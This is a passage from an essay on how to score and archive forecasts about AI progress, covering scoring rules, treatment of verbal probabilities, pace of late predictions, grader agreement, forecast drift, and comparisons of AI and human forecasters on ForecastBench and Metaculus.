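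A weakness of the CRPS is that it can give a forecast the same score whether the event happens in a year the forecaster thought likely or in one they ruled out. Suppose someone gives 2028 and 2040 a 50% chance each. Their score is three years if the event happens in either 2028 or 2034, even though they gave 2034 no chance. Their logarithmic score would be far worse for 2034.

For quantities such as revenue, the scorer also has to choose whether to measure error as a difference or a ratio. AI Digest's respondents forecast revenue of $16 billion for three AI companies, and the result was $30.4 billion. A forecast of $50 billion would have been further off in dollars ($19.6 billion against $14.4 billion) but closer as a ratio (too high by a factor of 1.6, against too low by a factor of 1.9). Ratios suit quantities that tend to multiply, but the scorer should choose the measure before seeing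 the result.

### Words such as "likely"

The archive should keep the speaker's exact word. The scorer can then try a range of percentages and report how much the choice matters.

| Wording | Percentages to try | Example | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High confidence" | 80–95% | Marcus's 17 predictions for 2025, 16 of them right by his own grading | 0.06–0.08 |
| "Quite likely" | 60–90% | Joy's breakthrough for assemblers by 2020, which didn't happen | 0.36–0.81 |
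| "More probable than not" | 51–75% | Good's ultraintelligent machine by 2000, which didn't happen | 0.26–0.56 |
| "May" or "could" | 5–60% | Minsky's machines that may surpass people "within our lifetime" | 0.003–0.36 |

The exact percentage chosen barely affects Marcus's score, but it can more than double Joy's. These ranges are only a suggestion, and a survey of how readers understand the words would provide better ones. Whatever the ranges, the scorer should say that one forecaster beat another only if the result holds for every percentage within them. "May" and "could" are compatible with so many probabilities that claims using them shouldn't get a score.

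### Late claims and "not before" claims

A claim that misses its deadline is wrong, but it helps to know whether the event came a little late, very late or never. "Pace" measures this:

Pace = predicted time / actual time

If a forecaster expects something in six months and it takes 18, the pace is 6/18, or 0.33. A pace above 1 means the event came early.

| Forecast | Predicted time | Actual time | Pace |
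|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 0.25 |
| *AI 2027*: the leading AI company is worth $500 billion | 2 months | 6 months | 0.33 |
| AI researchers' median: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 29 years | Under 2 years | About 17 |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 20 years | More than 66 years | Below 0.31 |

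A claim's pace should appear alongside its original verdict. Simon and Newell's chess forecast still failed, even though the error was one of timing. Claims about events that haven't happened yet should also be included, because leaving them out would make forecasters look more accurate than they were. Their pace can be given as an upper limit, which falls every year the event doesn't happen. Some claims can no longer come true. DARPA abandoned its robotic vehicle in 1987, so later self-driving cars can't make that project a success.

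An ordinary average of paces is misleading. If one event takes three times as long as predicted and another takes a third as long, their paces are 0.33 and 3. The average is 1.67, which makes the events look early overall. Multiplying the two paces and taking the square root gives 1, which treats early and late errors equally.

"Not before" claims should be scored the same way as "by" claims. If a skeptic is 90% confident that something won't happen before 2032, the scorer should record a 10% chance that it happens by the end of 2031. An advocate who is 90% confident that it will happen by then gets the same penalty for being wrong. The scorer can also calculate pace, which is the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. In 2018 Brooks wrote that a certain kind of driverless taxi service would come no earlier than 2032, a wait of at least 14 years. If Waymo's service in San Francisco counts,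 the wait was about six years, so the pace was at least 2.3.

The timing of grades can also favor one side. If a predicted event happens before the stated date, it proves a "by" claim right and a "not before" claim wrong, but if it hasn't happened, both claims stay open until that date. Halfway through a ten-year period, a tally of settled claims would contain only the advocates' successes and the skeptics' failures. Scorers can avoid this by grouping claims by deadline and grading each group only once it is due. Marking "not before" claims correct early because they look safe, as Brooks did in August 2026, favors the skeptics instead.

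### Comparing a forecaster with a baseline

The simplest measure of skill is the baseline forecast's score minus the forecaster's score on the same claims. A skeptic who predicts that AI will keep making mistakes shows little skill against a baseline of "no change", and so does an advocate who predicts faster chips when the baseline is "the trend continues".

Some scorers divide by the baseline's score instead, but *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) warns that skill scores are generally improper, even when they use a proper rule. Suppose the baseline gives an event a 10% chance. Its Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Dividing by these scores multiplies a forecaster's penalty by about 1.2 if the event happens and by 100 if it doesn't, so someone who believes the chance is 50% would get the best expected score by saying about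 1%. Subtraction avoids this problem because the forecaster can't change the baseline's score.

### Graders and related claims

At least two people should grade each claim separately, without seeing the speaker's name, employer or general opinion of AI. Whoever runs the scoring should also ask the graders which claims they recognized and check whether the grades for those claims differ from the rest.

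Raw agreement between graders can be misleading when most claims have the same result. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement *a* with the agreement *c* expected by chance:

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose two graders each mark 80% of claims false and the rest true. They would agree on 68% of claims by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, Cohen's κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The archive should publish the κ calculated before the graders discuss their differences, then show the forecaster's score twice, once with the disputed claims counted as true and once with them counted as false.

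Some claims will be impossible to grade. Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its early 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, even though it had chosen them for scoring.

The number of claims can also exaggerate the evidence. If *n* claims have an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as this many independent claims:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty claims with an average correlation of 0.3 provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight. An archive could similarly group forecasts about several mathematics tests and count the group once.

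### Forecasts that should not drift

Nobody can yet grade a forecast of AGI by 2030, but changes in the forecast can reveal a problem with it. Someone who expects to raise an estimate next month already has a reason to raise it now. A forecaster's probability today should therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might give later. Past changes shouldn't help anyone predict whether the next one will be up or down.

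The size of the changes matters too. If a good forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squares of all later changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a first forecast of 40%, that is 0.24. A forecaster who moves from 40% to 70%, back to 40% and up to 70% again has already reached 0.27 before the outcome is known. One such case could be bad luck, but a pattern of them would mean the forecaster overreacts to news.

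The test works best on forecasts of the probability of an event by a fixed date. It works less well on median dates, because a forecaster who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year will push the median back every year until it arrives. The chance that AGI would arrive that year offset this delay in the forecaster's expectations, but observers so far have seen only years without AGI.

AI Futures Project has published an unusually full history of its forecast dates for AGI since *AI 2027*. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the figures below come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The figures for April 2026 follow from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved the dates about a year and a half earlier.

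| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the authors) |

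Counting changes that fall between the table's rows, Kokotajlo moved his date later four times in a row between January 2025 and January 2026. Lifland moved his earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each change were equally likely to go either way, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, and five changes one time in 16. These runs might mean that both men reacted too slowly to news, but plenty of good forecasters would have a run like this by luck. Anyone who assumed in January 2026 that Kokotajlo would keep moving his date later would have been wrong.

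The November change followed METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many such revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", since AI companies had already described their rapid internal progress. If so, the change was predictable, but Mowshowitz wrote this afterward. A prediction dated August that the forecasters would soon revise their dates would be much better evidence. Their most aggressive model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance, but even a well-calibrated forecaster should see a 4% event happen about once in 25 times.

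The two histories also provide little more evidence than one would, because Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and respond to the same news. Some of the changes had other causes. Lifland's move to 2033, for example, came partly from correcting the group's model. Several newspapers then made the delay look larger by comparing the forecasters' old most likely year, 2027, with newer medians.

A better test would be to ask hundreds of forecasters every few months for the probability of AGI by a fixed date, then check whether each change in their forecasts helps predict the next. Even that would take years, because one report can move everyone's forecast at once.

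### Ways to game a score

Forecasters can raise their scores without becoming more accurate, either by making safe predictions or by choosing which questions to answer. Comparing forecasters with a baseline removes most of the benefit of safe predictions. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, requires answers to 95% of questions and counts each missing answer as a forecast of 50%. Metaculus ranks AI forecasters by total score instead of average score, so none can win by getting lucky on a few questions.

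Technical loopholes are harder to anticipate. Some Metaculus questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, could only have whole-number answers but accepted forecasts for decimals. Some bot makers put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without reflecting any knowledge of aircraft deliveries. Metaculus now converts such questions when it notices them.

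Self-grading helps record what the forecaster meant, but it needs an independent check. Lifland and Kokotajlo made this easier by publishing a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and result from their review of *AI 2027*. A blinded grader could rescore the predictions and report how much the estimate of the overall pace changes.

### AI as archivist and grader

Language models can search far more interviews and articles than people can, so they are well suited to finding claims. But they still miss some, as the small test on Asimov's article showed, so people should read a random sample of the documents and count the claims the models missed.

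Using models for grading is riskier because their training data may include a famous quotation and its reputation, which defeats blinding. Two models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake, and a model may have to grade claims about the company that built it. For now, it makes sense to use models to draft grades and have people decide the disputed or important cases.

The archive should also measure how often a model agrees with people. If they agree on 90 of 100 randomly chosen claims, the true agreement rate is probably between 83% and 94%. In an archive of 10,000 claims, that would mean roughly 600 to 1,700 disagreements.

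### AI as a rival forecaster

AI systems can also make forecasts of their own, which gives the archive another baseline. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index:

Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports forecasting scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. On this scale, perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores 50.

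The finding that some systems are level with superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The institute also warned that its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so it had to adjust for differences between their questions and the newer ones.

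Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the 2024 comparison worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little, whereas they normally work in teams and update. The company also argued that many questions could be answered from sports or climate databases, and that AI systems might be copying prediction markets. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds a superforecaster's point that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually win by chance.

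Good Judgment has a commercial interest in these objections, but they are reasonable. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) pointed out, in the models' favor, that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats the crowd's individual members.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether forecasters could beat the market prices that ForecastBench showed them. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price when Dominus tested them without the correction. ForecastBench's own basic models scored about 68 on market questions when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. Submitting the price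 unchanged would have scored about 71. An archive should therefore record what information each forecaster had, although these results don't prove that any system copied the market.

Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions had fallen 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed. ForecastBench had rescaled the index as its pool of questions became harder. An archive should therefore save the original forecasts as well as the scores.

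Metaculus provides a fairer comparison, because its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots. They have three days and can discuss their answers, and neither side sees the other's forecasts. For each question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots averaged −20. This means that it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did (for example, 41% instead of 50%). Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in its July 2026 article, but the lead had almost gone by the next results. The bots averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Neither difference was statistically significant.

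The bots have succeeded mostly on questions that resolve within months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that researchers still think they trail superforecasters on them. Like people, AI systems have also had difficulty forecasting AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. After OpenAI's solution in September, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of 3.0.
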